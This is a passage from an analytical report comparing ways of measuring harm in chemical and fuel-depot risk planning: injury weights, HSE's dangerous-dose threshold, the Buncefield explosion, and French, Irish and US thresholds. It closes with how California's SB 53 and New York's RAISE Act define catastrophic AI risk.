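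The average weight across all serious injuries was 0.12 using the gamble and 0.44 using the payment questions. One is below 0.28 and the other is above it, so the same survey can support either ranking of A and B.

O'Reilly and colleagues had good reason to trust the gamble more. Survey respondents valued two cuts in the risk of the same injury, one of 4 in 100,000 and one of 12 in 100,000. Judging from the resulting ratios, they seem to have offered only about a quarter more money for a cut three times as large. Interviewers reported that some respondents had a fixed budget for safety and spent it whatever the product did. The payment answers also failed to separate bad injuries from mild ones. They gave a few days in hospital followed by full recovery within four months a weight of 0.21, ten times the figure from the gamble.

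But 0.12 is an average over very different injuries. The gamble gave a weight of 0.02 for that short hospital stay and 0.23 for an injury that leaves permanent pain and substantial disability. Many people ranked severe permanent brain damage as bad as death or worse, which would mean a weight of 1 or more. Using 0.12 would badly undercount the harm from a release that left most of its survivors with such brain damage, even if 0.12 were exactly right for road accidents.

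The government adopted values much closer to those from the gamble. In a written answer to the House of Lords, a minister said that the government now valued a serious road injury at £74,480, more than three times the previous figure (Hansard, *HL Deb 08 December 1993 vol 550 cc77-8WA*, 1993). The change more than tripled the measured harm from these injuries, although British roads had not become more dangerous. *Valuation of Road Accidents* (Hopkin and Simpson, 1995) reports that a year later the government valued a serious injury at £89,380 and a death at £784,090, including lost earnings and medical care. These values give a serious injury a weight of 0.11 relative to a death.

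The weight was still 0.11 in 2012. According to a government methodology note, *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain*, officials update the old figures in line with national income per head. This raises the values of a death and an injury together, so the ratio between them can barely change, even if medicine or public opinion has changed since the 1990s.

Health economists instead measure lost health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. If a woman has 40 years left to live and an injury permanently reduces her quality of life by a tenth, she loses the equivalent of 4 healthy years, so the injury counts as 0.1 of her death. Six months at half quality would count as about 0.006. For a man with five years left, the same six months would count as 0.05, so a fixed weight for each grade of injury has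 to assume a typical age.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American lorries and buses, uses weights of this kind. Its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a moderate injury as 0.047, a serious injury as 0.105, a severe injury as 0.266 and a critical injury as 0.593. FMCSA adds medical bills and lost work separately. Similarly, RSSB's *The power of health and wellbeing data* describes an index for illness among rail workers, with weights drawn from the health economics literature.

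Other weights are conventions. European Union railway safety rules count one serious injury as 0.1 of a death, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*. The ten-to-one ratio is easy to remember and close to the gamble's result, and a convention can be very useful if everyone follows it. But the ratio is so round that probably nobody measured it.

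RSSB's *Specification for research project* (2019) says that Britain's rail injury weights at that time came from extensive research and public focus groups. RSSB changed both the grades and the weights in January 2021, and its *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021) says the main reason was to match the grades to newer accident-reporting law. 200 passengers taken to hospital with minor injuries counted as one death under the older weights and count as five under the present ones. The legal grades also produce an odd result, because the definitions, read literally, count a track worker's broken arm as 1/8 of a death and a passenger's as 1/40 if an ambulance takes the passenger to hospital.

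The table applies several of these weights to every survivor of A and B.

| Weight | Where it comes from | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counting deaths | 400 | 20 |
| 0.1 | European rail convention | 460 | 218 |
| 0.12 | British survey, gamble | 472 | 258 |
| 0.266 | FMCSA, severe injury | 560 | 547 |
| 0.44 | British survey, payment | 664 | 891 |
| 0.593 | FMCSA, critical injury | 756 | 1,194 |
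| 1 | Dangerous dose | 1,000 | 2,000 |

B would be worse only if the typical survivor had an injury at least as bad as FMCSA's severe grade, or if the payment answers were right after all. Under HSE's definition, a dangerous dose seriously injures only "some" people, so A is very probably the worse release, and the threshold ranks the two in the wrong order.

### What each method needs to know

A threshold needs one dose for each substance. HSE has one for N,N-dimethylaniline, an industrial chemical, but its table has no data for the dose that would kill half the people exposed. An assessor can therefore draw planning zones around a store of the chemical, but cannot use the table to estimate how many people a leak would kill.

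Estimating deaths takes at least two numbers for each substance, one for the position of the dose-response curve and one for its steepness. Weighting with three grades of injury takes a curve for each grade and one for death, plus three weights, or at least eleven numbers in all. HSE says toxicologists could use its procedure to find the toxic load for any other level of harm, but inhalation tests seldom record the injury data they would need.

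A cruder weighting needs much less information. HSE's short cut for safety reports already divides casualties into deaths and injuries using two loads, so an operator would need only one weight to add them up. In the simple chlorine cloud, the short cut gives 47 deaths and 53 injuries for every 100 people who receive a dangerous dose. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the total only from about 52 to about 58, because so many of the people die. For release B, where few die, the same change raises the total from 218 to 416. Disputes about weights therefore matter mostly for accidents that injure many people and kill few of them.

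Analysts don't need the missing curves after an accident, because nobody has to predict the injuries. The railways keep a national database of injuries, so an analyst only has to count the people in each grade and multiply by the weights. The grades can be wrong, because police officers at the roadside, for example, often record a minor injury as serious. RSSB values FWI because it puts common, mild accidents on the same scale as rare, severe ones. A year of slips and falls at stations can add up to more harm than a derailment, and an analyst who counted only deaths could easily miss this.

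Weighting also suits decisions about money. English law has long required a "computation" that puts the risk on one scale and the cost of averting it on the other, according to the Edwards judgment, quoted by the International Railway Safety Council (2017). Comparing the two requires a common unit, so rail companies convert FWI into pounds by multiplying it by the value of preventing one fatality. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail safety regulator, expects a company to make an improvement if it costs less than its benefit is worth. If it costs more, the company must still make it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

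Suppose new handrails would keep four passengers a year out of hospital and cut the yearly chance of a death by 2 percentage points. The yearly benefit would be 4/40 + 0.02 = 0.12 fatality-equivalents. At the government's 2012 road-safety value of about £1.7 million per death, the handrails would be worth about £200,000 a year.

To do this sum with dangerous doses, an assessor would first have to assign a value to each one. A sensible value would depend on how many recipients die and how badly the survivors are injured, which an assessor using HSE's threshold does not need to know.

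The facts that injury weighting requires are hard to obtain when forecasting a rare chemical release, because so few accidents have left usable records. A dangerous-dose threshold requires less information, and toxicologists can roughly supply it.

Injury weighting can still be used for rare accidents if enough similar ones have been seen to know how the injuries divide up. RSSB also uses FWI in its Safety Risk Model, which forecasts the harm from many kinds of accident on the network, including derailments of passenger trains. These derailments are rare, but railways have enough records of them to show roughly what share of passengers are killed, badly hurt or bruised. ORR warns that measures based on past outcomes do not always predict future problems, and it also relies on inspections and near misses.

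### The case for each

An advocate of weighting can point to improvements that don't change a threshold count. Suppose a faster shut-off valve cuts the deaths in release A from 400 to 100, but 1,000 people still receive a dangerous dose. The threshold count stays the same, while the total with injuries weighted at 0.1 falls from 460 to 190. Under the threshold, an owner who wanted smaller planning zones would have no reason to buy the valve, even though it would save 300 lives.

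HSE could reply that few real valves would have such a narrow effect. A shorter release usually lowers the dose at every distance, so the contour moves inwards and the owner gets some credit. HSE could add that the figure of 300 lives comes from a toxicity curve that might be badly wrong. If people in a panic breathe as hard as one estimate quoted by Nussey and colleagues assumed, many of those 300 would die anyway. Both points are fair, but the first only makes the problem smaller, and the second leaves the council with no estimate of how many lives the valve would save, which it would surely want to know.

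The best argument for the threshold is that it leaves less to dispute. If planning advice depended on weights, a developer's expert could defend 0.44 and an objector's expert could defend 0.12, both citing the same survey. They could also argue about how many people would fall into each grade. With a dangerous dose, HSE has already set a single number for each gas.

A regulator could fix the weights in the same way, as the railways and the European Union have done, and could also publish standard injury curves. The results would be just as consistent, though they would contain more explicit guesses. HSE's method makes an implicit guess by in effect setting the weight of a survivor at 1, which is further from the survey's average for serious injuries than either 0.12 or 0.44. This matters little when HSE sets a limit for one kind of hazard, because it can adjust the limit to compensate. It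 matters more when HSE compares hazards that kill very different shares of the people they reach, because no single adjustment can correct for that.

Some people object to adding injuries to deaths at all. By the rail weights, preventing 1,001 bruises is better than preventing one death, and many would refuse that trade however many bruises it prevented. A threshold avoids the trade by giving a bruise no weight. But weighting can do the same by setting its lowest grade at 0, so the objection applies to particular weights rather than to weighting in general. A threshold also involves trades between harms above the line. A regulator using it would prevent release B, with 20 deaths, before release A, with 400. Several thresholds, each with its own limit, would avoid some of these trades without requiring anyone to decide how many injuries equal a death.

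## What did the Buncefield explosion show about the method?

A measure of harm is only useful if the assessor applies it to the right accidents. HSE had based its planning zones around the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire on the assumption that the accident would be a burning pool of petrol. On Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and formed a large cloud of vapour, which exploded. Nobody died, but the explosions injured more than 40 people and struck a depot that had been supplying half of Heathrow airport's fuel, according to the UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (2008).

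### The accident HSE had planned for

HSE first set a consultation distance of 250 metres from the depot's boundary, a standard figure for a fire inside the bund, the wall built around a tank to contain spilt fuel. In 1996 HSE assessed the site individually and assumed that petrol from a burst tank would surge over the bund before catching fire. HSE then reduced the distance to 190 metres, and to 185 after another assessment in 2001. The inner and middle zones ended at 120 and 135 metres. Between 1991 and 2005, planners consulted HSE on 28 proposals near the depot, and HSE advised against four.

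The blast reached much further than the fire would have. Crossthwaite used the damage to nearby buildings to estimate an overpressure of 160 mbar, slightly above the dangerous dose, at 220 to 318 metres from the centre of the cloud, 80 mbar at 293 to 528 metres, and 30 mbar at 463 to 783 metres. HSE did not measure its planning zones from the centre of the cloud, so these distances are not directly comparable with them, but a dangerous blast very probably crossed the outer boundary of the zones. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board said that neither HSE nor the industry had considered such an explosion reasonably foreseeable.

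### The wrong accident and the wrong measure

Measuring harm differently would not have corrected this mistake. Crossthwaite modelled pool fires at the depot and found that they would not kill anyone in the neighbouring buildings. If HSE had based its zones on deaths but still assumed a pool fire, the zones would probably have been smaller. For a burning pool 100 metres across, Crossthwaite's distance for someone running away falls from 85 metres at 1,000 tdu to 70 metres at 1,800 tdu, the half-lethal dose. Injury weighting would have added some burns to the total, but no injuries from the blast.

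Dutch planners had for many years used the risk of death, the measure that the Board wanted Britain to adopt. But Crossthwaite thought that older Dutch assessments of similar depots had probably assumed pool fires too, which would have put their risk contours much closer to the tanks. The Dutch planners would therefore probably have missed the same accident.

HSE could also plan for an explosion with a measure it already had, a blast threshold of 140 mbar. Crossthwaite mapped how often explosions at the depot would exceed it.

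### The Board's case against the dangerous dose

The Board nevertheless wanted HSE to change the measure as well. It called the dangerous dose "entirely sensible in its time", but thought HSE was probably the only body that used it for planning. It mainly objected that the measure hides large differences in deaths, which makes it hard to compare hazards or sites. It also wanted people to be able to compare the risk from a depot with everyday risks, which statistics usually express as deaths. It recommended that HSE use the individual risk of death everywhere, and that planners also consider societal risk.

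The objection about comparisons is sound, but the Board's explanation of it is doubtful. The Board said that death was more likely than other kinds of harm at a fuel depot. But its own consultant, Crossthwaite, assumed that serious injury was twice as likely as death in most types of building, and the Buncefield explosion injured dozens of people and killed none.

His figures also suggest that a dangerous dose at a depot could kill a larger or smaller share of people than one at a chlorine plant. If identical buildings were spread evenly across the area where the Buncefield blast exceeded 140 mbar, between about 14% and 68% of the people inside would die, depending on the type of building and on which of Crossthwaite's two estimates of the blast is right. In the simple chlorine cloud described earlier, about 50% of the people who received at least a dangerous dose died. As the Board said,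 the two hazards are hard to compare.

The Board also argued that, at refineries, HSE could not add a zone drawn around a single fire to a calculated risk from toxic gas. That is because the protection approach doesn't calculate how likely the fire is. If HSE calculated the likelihood of a dangerous dose from the fire, it could add the two risks without switching its measure of harm to deaths.

HSE had already used the scaled risk integral to take account of how many people might receive a dangerous dose, so the Board went too far when it also said that societal risk could not enter planning while HSE kept the dangerous dose. The Board's reason was that HSE's societal criterion counts deaths, and HSE could not compare the number of people who might receive a dangerous dose with a limit of 50 deaths.

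The Board's proposal also fits poorly with its other complaint, that HSE ignored damage to property, jobs and daily life. The Board thought Buncefield amply showed why planners should consider these losses, but the count of deaths it preferred also leaves them out, and would record no harm at Buncefield because nobody died there. The Board acknowledged that such a count leaves out serious injury too.

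### The trial analysis

The Board commissioned the engineering consultancy Det Norske Veritas, where Crossthwaite worked, to show what risk-based planning might look like at a fuel depot. Crossthwaite modelled 16 tanks in the western part of Buncefield, nine of which held petrol. He included pool fires, explosions and flash fires, in which a cloud burns without a damaging blast. He combined the likelihood of each accident with the chance of death in the surrounding buildings.

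His estimate of how likely an explosion was depended heavily on whose records he used. A major oil company's records implied a large overflow from one of the nine petrol tanks about once in 110 years. Records from Lastfire, a group of oil companies that studies tank fires, implied one about once in 4,200 years. The table shows how often a vapour cloud from the tanks would explode. It excludes a separate explosion at the tanker loading area.

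| Overfilling records | Tank failure rates | Average time between explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Major oil company | HSE | 7,200 years |
| Lastfire | HSE | 38,000 years |
| Lastfire | Dutch | 179,000 years |
| Lastfire, with spills stopped within 10 minutes | Dutch | 262,000 years |

The Buncefield explosion provides a rough check on these figures. The UK Government reported that regulators had identified 50 sites similar enough to pose the same potential risk. If all 50 matched the model, the first row's figures would imply one such explosion in Britain about every 140 years, and about a 23% chance of at least one in the 37 years between the depot's opening and the accident. The third row's figures would imply one about every 3,600 years, and about a 1% chance over the same period. One explosion can't establish the rate, but it fits the oil company's records much better.

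Crossthwaite found that one building, Northgate, contributed most of the societal risk. He assumed it held 400 of the 738 people in the nearby buildings during the day. Moving it further from the depot in the model reduced the risk. By the Dutch method, the depot's societal risk was above the official guideline, although a Dutch authority could still accept the risk if it explained why. A map of individual risk would not have shown this problem, whether it showed the risk of death or of a dangerous dose.

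Crossthwaite concluded that such an analysis was possible "reasonably quickly and without significant expense", but he acknowledged its weaknesses. There were almost no data on how often large clouds ignite, and none on how often a burning cloud around storage tanks explodes. He fitted his blast estimates to the damage at Buncefield, so their agreement with that damage is not an independent test. He left out the further fires and explosions that would follow if the first blast broke open other tanks. The Board noted that neither it nor outside reviewers had approved the assumptions.

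The estimated frequency of large overflows differed by a factor of nearly 40 between the two sets of overfilling records. Counting deaths would make the result easier to compare with other risks, but it would not reduce this uncertainty.

### What the casualties reveal

Counting only deaths gives Buncefield a score of 0. If there were 40 injuries and each counted as 0.1 of a death, the score would be 4. Under the rail weights for members of the public, the total would be 1 if all 40 people were taken straight to hospital, and 0.04 if they all had lesser injuries. A count of dangerous doses would depend on how many people were in buildings where the blast reached 140 mbar, including any who escaped unhurt.

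All of these totals depend on who happened to be there. If the blast at Northgate was between 140 and 350 mbar, Crossthwaite assumed a 16% chance of death for people in that type of building, which implies a 32% chance of serious injury. He also assumed that 10 people were in the building at night.

| Measure | Working day, 400 people | Night, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses | 400 | 10 |
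| Expected deaths | 64 | 1.6 |
| Deaths plus serious injuries at 0.1 | 77 | 1.9 |

The night figures are a fortieth of the day figures by every measure. Injury weighting gives a broken leg more weight than a bruise, but it can't include the injuries that absent office workers would have suffered. An analyst who judged the depot by its actual casualties would therefore badly underestimate the harm the same explosion could do on a working day.

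However, the timing may not have been pure luck. If Northgate were full for 50 hours a week and had 10 people in it the rest of the time, an explosion at a random hour would kill about 20 people on average. But in Crossthwaite's model, a cloud large enough to explode formed only in still or nearly still air. He thought those conditions were unlikely during the day, but used the same weather for day and night to keep the model simple. The true average is therefore probably lower than 20, though well above zero.

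HSE's planning maps avoid part of this problem, because they show the danger at a place whether or not anyone is there. The area where the blast exceeded 140 mbar was the same size on that Sunday as it would have been on a Monday. This advantage comes from mapping individual risk rather than from using the dangerous dose, since a map of the risk of death would have it too.

### What HSE changed

In 2007, HSE consulted the public on planning around large petrol depots (CD211) and on societal risk (CD212). It had also commissioned the consultancy Environmental Resources Management to review its advice. The resulting report, HSE's *Revised land use planning arrangements around large scale petroleum depots*, offered two options, both of which would restrict building more than the existing rules did.

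A second report, HSE's *Review of significance of societal risk* (RR512), recommended a new zone extending 150 metres from large petrol stores, inside a 250-metre inner zone. Within 150 metres, HSE would advise against every normally occupied building. The report called this precautionary and concluded that strict control in the inner zone would make further limits on increases in societal risk unnecessary. That may be true of new buildings, but such control would not protect people already working in a building like Northgate.

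HSE adopted the 150-metre limit and called the area within it a development proximity zone. It also extended the consultation distance to 400 metres, but only for new planning applications. In a study of a fuel depot in Jersey, the engineering firm Atkins mapped a possible version of the new scheme, with zones ending at 150, 250, 300 and 400 metres. HSE still applies the 150-metre zone, which it measures from the edge of the bunds. Planners must refer applications within the zone to HSE staff instead of using the web app.

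According to the Board, the new consultation distance covered the area of damage seen at Buncefield and was meant to last until researchers understood the explosion better. HSE had therefore again based its advice largely on one accident, this time a much larger one. The Board accepted that caution was justified, but warned that the distance could be very restrictive if operators found better ways to prevent overfilling.

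A large majority of those who replied to CD212 wanted planners to take societal risk into account. A small number were concerned about how imprecise the calculations were, according to a summary of the replies on the website of the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025). Ministers agreed that HSE should include societal risk in its planning advice, but HSE's standard table still leaves out the existing population.

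HSE has also kept the dangerous dose. The UK Government's November 2008 response did not address the Board's planning proposals, leaving them for the Communities Secretary to answer. HSE's principles for its current methodology include considering "the risk of serious injury, including that of fatality". This repeats its 1989 argument that deaths alone are too narrow a measure, but does not answer the Board's objection about comparisons. Cost may be another reason, since a new measure would require new risk limits and new maps for sites across the country. That would justify a slow change, but HSE could publish the risk of death alongside its present zones without moving any of them.

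## Can several thresholds do better than one?

A regulator can set several harm thresholds instead of one, each with its own rule. France does this around its chemical plants, where the rules for new construction depend on whether an accident could cause lasting injury, kill about one in a hundred of the people exposed, or kill more. A council can then see how bad the harm would be without anyone having to decide how many injuries equal a death.

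HSE also draws three zones, but they differ only in how likely a dangerous dose is, whereas France's thresholds separate areas by how severe the harm would be.

### France's zones

France's thresholds come from the Ministère de l'écologie et du développement durable's *Arrêté du 29/09/05 relatif à l'évaluation et à la prise en compte* (2005), an order on how to assess accidents at hazardous sites. It defines three zones of danger to human life:

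| Zone | Gas | Heat | Blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant danger | Irreversible injury begins | 600 tdu or 3 kW/m² | 50 mbar |
| Serious danger | 1% die | 1,000 tdu or 5 kW/m² | 140 mbar |
| Very serious danger | 5% die | 1,800 tdu or 8 kW/m² | 200 mbar |

The heat and blast thresholds for serious danger are the same as HSE's dangerous dose. For heat, the assessor uses either a flux of 5 kW/m² or a dose of 1,000 tdu, whichever reaches further from the fire. At 5 kW/m², it takes about two minutes to receive 1,000 tdu, so the flux line is further out in shorter fires and the dose line is further out in longer ones. Another blast line, at 20 mbar, marks where breaking windows could hurt people.

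The zones alone do not settle what people may build, because France also considers how likely each accident is. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a Danish review of national methods, describes the procedure. Assessors sort accidents into five frequency classes, from A (the most frequent) to E (the rarest), and count ten accidents in one class as one in the class above. For each place on the map, they find the worst harm that any accident could do there. They then add up the frequencies of the accidents that could do that much harm and look up the hazard level:

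| Worst harm at the place | More than one D | Between five Es and one D | Less than five Es |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Very high + | Very high | High + |
| Serious | High + | High | Medium + |
| Significant | Medium + | Medium | Low |
| Broken glass only | Low | Low | Low |

France generally bans new homes and businesses where the level is High or worse, and allows them on conditions where it is Medium or Medium +. For blast, conditions also apply at the Low level because of the danger from broken glass. The authorities can buy existing buildings compulsorily at the two Very high levels, and owners can insist on selling where the level is High or worse. At the Medium levels, a plan may instead call for protective work such as explosion-proof windows. As a rule of thumb, this work should cost no more than a tenth of the value of what it protects.

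This method can separate the two invented chlorine releases that HSE's map could not. Release A killed 400 of 1,000 people, and release B killed 20 of 2,000. Suppose again that each happens once in a million years. With the curve fitted to HSE's chlorine loads, the French rules put the estate in A in the very serious zone and rate it High +, so France would normally ban new homes there. They put the estate in B at the edge of the serious zone and rate it Medium +, so a developer could build there subject to conditions.

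### What the French tiers leave out

France's two lethal thresholds for gas are close together. On the same chlorine curve, the concentration that kills 5% of people is about a quarter higher than the one that kills 1%. In the simple cloud used earlier, if the 1% line is 1,000 metres from the tank, the 5% line is at about 900 metres. The serious zone is therefore a ring about 100 metres wide, while the very serious zone groups together all risks of death from 5% to near certainty.

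An extra threshold at 50% deaths would help, and HSE already publishes the loads needed to set it. It would not fully solve the problem, because any threshold puts some very different cases on the same side. Release A, with 40% deaths, would fall just short of the 50% threshold.

The same tier also represents different levels of harm for different hazards. France's threshold for very serious danger from heat is 1,800 tdu, a dose that kills about half of the people exposed according to the British figures, whereas a gas dose at the equivalent threshold kills 5%. French assessors map gas, heat and blast separately, so they avoid adding these unequal harms together. But the same label and building rules apply on each map.

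Because assessors count only the worst harm at each place, they can miss a large difference in risk. Suppose one class E accident could put a plot of land in the very serious zone, so the plot is rated High +. A second plot faces the same accident and also twenty class D accidents that could cause serious danger. The second plot is clearly a worse place to live, but it is also rated High +.

France has an implicit exchange rate between its tiers. When deciding whether to approve a plant, officials rate each possible accident by how many people are in each zone. According to the Danish review, an accident reaches the top class if it puts more than 10 people in very serious danger, more than 100 in serious danger or more than 1,000 in significant danger. These thresholds fall by a factor of ten with each lower class. One person in the very serious zone therefore counts as much as ten in the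 serious zone or a hundred in the significant zone, giving weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

Under the 2005 order, if the three counts put an accident in different classes, the assessor uses the most serious class. This can give odd results. An accident with 9 people in very serious danger, 90 in serious danger and 900 in significant danger reaches only the second-highest class, because no single count passes the limit for the top class. An accident with 11 people in very serious danger and nobody else affected reaches the top class. Adding the counts with the implied weights would give the first accident a score of 27 and the second 11. The Danish review shows that a plant with an accident in the top class cannot get approval however rare the accident is, while a plant with an accident in the class below can, if the accident is rare enough and the operator takes every practicable precaution.

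### Thresholds for emergencies

The best-known graded thresholds for gases are American. The Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) help emergency services and planners prepare for accidental or terrorist releases, and each gas has three:

- AEGL-1 is the concentration at which people would feel notable discomfort.
- AEGL-2 is where they would suffer irreversible effects or find it harder to escape.
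- AEGL-3 is where the gas would threaten their lives or kill them.

Toxicologists set each level for five exposure times, from 10 minutes to 8 hours. The levels are meant for the general population, including susceptible people but not the hyper-susceptible (Trainor, Macbeth and colleagues, 2006, *A methodology to prioritise substances for possible further development of Acute Exposure Threshold Levels (AETLs)*).

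EPA's *Chlorine Results* gives an AEGL-1 of 0.5 ppm for a 30-minute exposure to chlorine. The table compares the three AEGLs with the levels that European regulators use or propose for planning.

| Level | Chlorine for 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| AEGL-1, discomfort | 0.5 ppm |
| AEGL-2, lasting injury or difficulty escaping | 2.8 ppm |
| AEGL-3, danger to life | 28 ppm |
| Ireland (draft), 1% die | 43 ppm |
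| HSE's SLOT, the dangerous dose | 60 ppm |
| HSE's SLOD, half die | 127 ppm |
| France, 5% die | 183 ppm |

HSE's dangerous dose is about twice AEGL-3 and more than twenty times AEGL-2, partly because emergency planners and land-use planners make different decisions. An incident commander wants to move people or get them indoors before they are hurt, and needs to know where the gas could stop them escaping. Too much caution in an emergency may disrupt people's afternoon, but in land-use planning it can keep land empty for decades. In the simple cloud, if the dangerous dose reaches 1,000 metres, AEGL-3 reaches about 1.5 kilometres, AEGL-2 about 4.6 and AEGL-1 about 11. Few councils could refuse housing out to 11 kilometres because of a risk of sore eyes.

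HSE also accounts for likelihood separately, so its dose doesn't have to be the only source of caution. But Trainor and colleagues warn that too much caution is harmful in emergencies too, because it can lead to needless mass evacuations and send help to the wrong places.

The French figure is harder to explain, because it is supposed to kill 5% of people but is higher than the concentration that HSE expects to kill half. On the curve fitted to HSE's loads, 183 ppm would kill about 87%, and on the Irish curve about 71%. Tissot, Baulig and Pichard (2005), in *Détermination des Seuils d'Effets Létaux 5% (SEL05) dans le cadre de la mise en place des PPRT*, calculated the figure from two studies of mice. They made no further allowance for differences between mice and people, because mice are especially sensitive to chlorine. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 61 to 224 ppm, and the lower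 end is almost exactly HSE's dangerous dose. With that much uncertainty, the small gap between a 1% tier and a 5% tier means little.

The mildest tier can be easier to establish, because researchers can test for mild irritation in volunteers but can't test for lasting injury or death that way. According to National Academies Press, AEGL-1 for chlorine is based on studies of healthy people, people prone to allergies and people with asthma.

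### The European attempt at common levels

European regulators considered joining the American programme, then tried to develop their own method. The ACUTEX project began in December 2002 with nine partners from government, industry and research, led by the French institute INERIS. It was due to last three years and produce trial thresholds for 21 substances, including chlorine. The planned tiers ranged from passing discomfort, through severe and lasting harm, to danger to life. Each country would decide how to use the thresholds in planning.

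Setting the thresholds could have been a large task. By September 2003 the Americans had final AEGLs for only 18 of their 371 priority substances. Trainor and colleagues consulted the French, Italian and British authorities, and estimated that Europe would need thresholds for little more than 50 high-priority substances. They described a full European programme only as a possibility. Two decades later, national methods still differ. When Ireland recently proposed new toxicity figures, it took them mainly from the Dutch institute RIVM.

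### Counting deaths in the Netherlands and Ireland

The Netherlands and Ireland base their planning limits on the risk of death alone. According to the Danish review, a Dutch order of 2004 capped the yearly risk of death at 1 cpm wherever there were homes, schools, hospitals or large shops. For scattered houses, small shops and business areas, the same figure was a target that authorities could exceed under certain conditions. Until 2010, existing plants only had to meet a limit of 10 cpm. Dutch authorities also had to consider societal risk.

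Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) uses a table of advice very like HSE's, but measures harm by the risk of death, as the Buncefield Board wanted. HSA's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice*, a draft issued for consultation in March 2026, proposes zones that end where the yearly risk of death is 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm. For a new plant, it proposes limiting the risk to 1 cpm for the public and 5 cpm at neighbouring workplaces.

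A limit of 1 cpm is looser when it applies to death, as in Ireland, than when it applies to a dangerous dose, as in HSE's zones. At the small chlorine plant that Nussey and colleagues studied, the risk of a dangerous dose falls to 1 cpm at about 480 metres. If the risk of a half-lethal dose is close to the risk of death, the risk of death falls to 1 cpm somewhere between 240 and 350 metres. Ireland's lower outer limit partly makes up for this, since its 0.1 cpm line for death would be roughly 500 to 700 metres out, compared with about 830 metres for HSE's 0.3 cpm line. Real Irish zones would also depend on Irish assumptions about leaks and toxicity.

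HSA calculates deaths with probits. For heat, its formula gives a 1% death rate at about 8 kW/m² for a minute, or 960 tdu, which is very close to HSE's dangerous dose. For blast, its formula gives a 1% death rate outdoors at 168 mbar. HSA warns against using the blast formula for people indoors because it doesn't account for collapsing buildings. When drawing zones, HSA uses a separate curve for people in a typical brick house.

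The proposed chlorine probit shows how much a technical revision can change. It has an exponent n of 1.04, where HSE uses 2:

probit = –11.4535 + 1.93 × ln(c^1.04 × t)

For a 30-minute exposure, this formula implies that HSE's dangerous dose would kill nearly 5% of people, rather than 1%. For an hour, it puts the concentration that kills 1% at about 22 ppm, compared with HSE's 42. The two agree at about 15 minutes, and the Irish formula is less cautious for shorter releases. For five minutes, it gives about 242 ppm, compared with HSE's 147.

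In a note to the consultation, HSA explains that it is changing the probits because it considers RIVM's the most recent and best documented, since a published report shows how RIVM derived each one from the experiments. HSA also proposes to assume larger leaks, equal to the biggest pipe connection on a vessel instead of a 10 mm pipe, and, for some installations, leaks that happen ten times as often. It adds instructions for modelling explosions like the one at Buncefield, which can account for most of the risk at medium and long distances from large petrol sites. These changes would tend to enlarge the zones, and for some sites they may matter more than the choice between counting deaths and counting dangerous doses.

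Another proposal would fill a gap in HSE's present table, which leaves out the people already living near a site. HSA could advise against a development that was acceptable by itself if several like it would together create too much societal risk. This would also stop a developer from splitting one large estate into several small applications.

To measure societal risk, Ireland's HSA multiplies an accident's frequency in cpm by the number of deaths. It advises against any plan whose total exceeds 10,000, which matches HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. If the total is between 100 and 10,000, the applicant must show that they have made all practicable efforts to reduce the risk. If each release happens once in a million years, A scores 400 and B scores 20. The method therefore ranks the two correctly, but it leaves out B's 1,980 survivors, however badly hurt they are.

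### Are the tiers worth the trouble?

France's method takes B's survivors into account and allows different responses to different harms. Stronger windows may be enough where the main danger is flying glass, whereas people close to a tank that could burst may need to move. A council can't tell which of these it needs from a total in fatality-equivalents, because the same total could come from many cuts or one death. Separate limits also stop an operator from offsetting too many deaths by preventing bruises, which will appeal to people who object to adding injuries to deaths.

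The need for extra data is a serious drawback. Tissot and colleagues tried to set 5% thresholds for eight gases and failed for two, acrylonitrile and hydrazine. For both, the concentration that should kill 5% of people came out lower than the one experts had already set for 1%, which is impossible. For acrylonitrile, they had divided the animal result by ten because species break the chemical down differently. For hydrazine, the studies were so poor that the experts had used the bottom of the confidence interval. Each precaution was reasonable, but the tiers ended up in the wrong order. HSE may set a doubtful threshold for such a gas too, but with only one threshold, the error would not show up as a contradiction.

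Tiers can also give conflicting verdicts. Suppose a regulator limits the yearly risk of death to 1 cpm and the risk of lasting injury to 10 cpm, and a company has two possible designs for a plant:

| Design | Risk of death | Risk of lasting injury |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 cpm | 30 cpm |
| Second | 2 cpm | 5 cpm |

Each design breaks one limit, so the regulator rejects both. That may be right if the company can find a better design. But if the plant has to be built and these are the only options, the limits don't show which is safer. The second design is better if a lasting injury counts as more than 0.06 of a death, and the first is better if it counts as less. A regulator who chooses between them is implicitly taking a position on that weight.

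## What harm do existing AI laws and company policies set limits on?

HSE, France and Ireland all combine a level of harm with a limit on its likelihood. The main AI laws and company policies also describe a level of harm, often as a number of people killed or seriously injured in one event, but their definitions don't include a maximum yearly chance of that harm. They mostly call for companies to find out what their AI models can do and to add safeguards as the models become more capable.

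### How the documents define harm

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a model that does at least one of these things:

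- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way.

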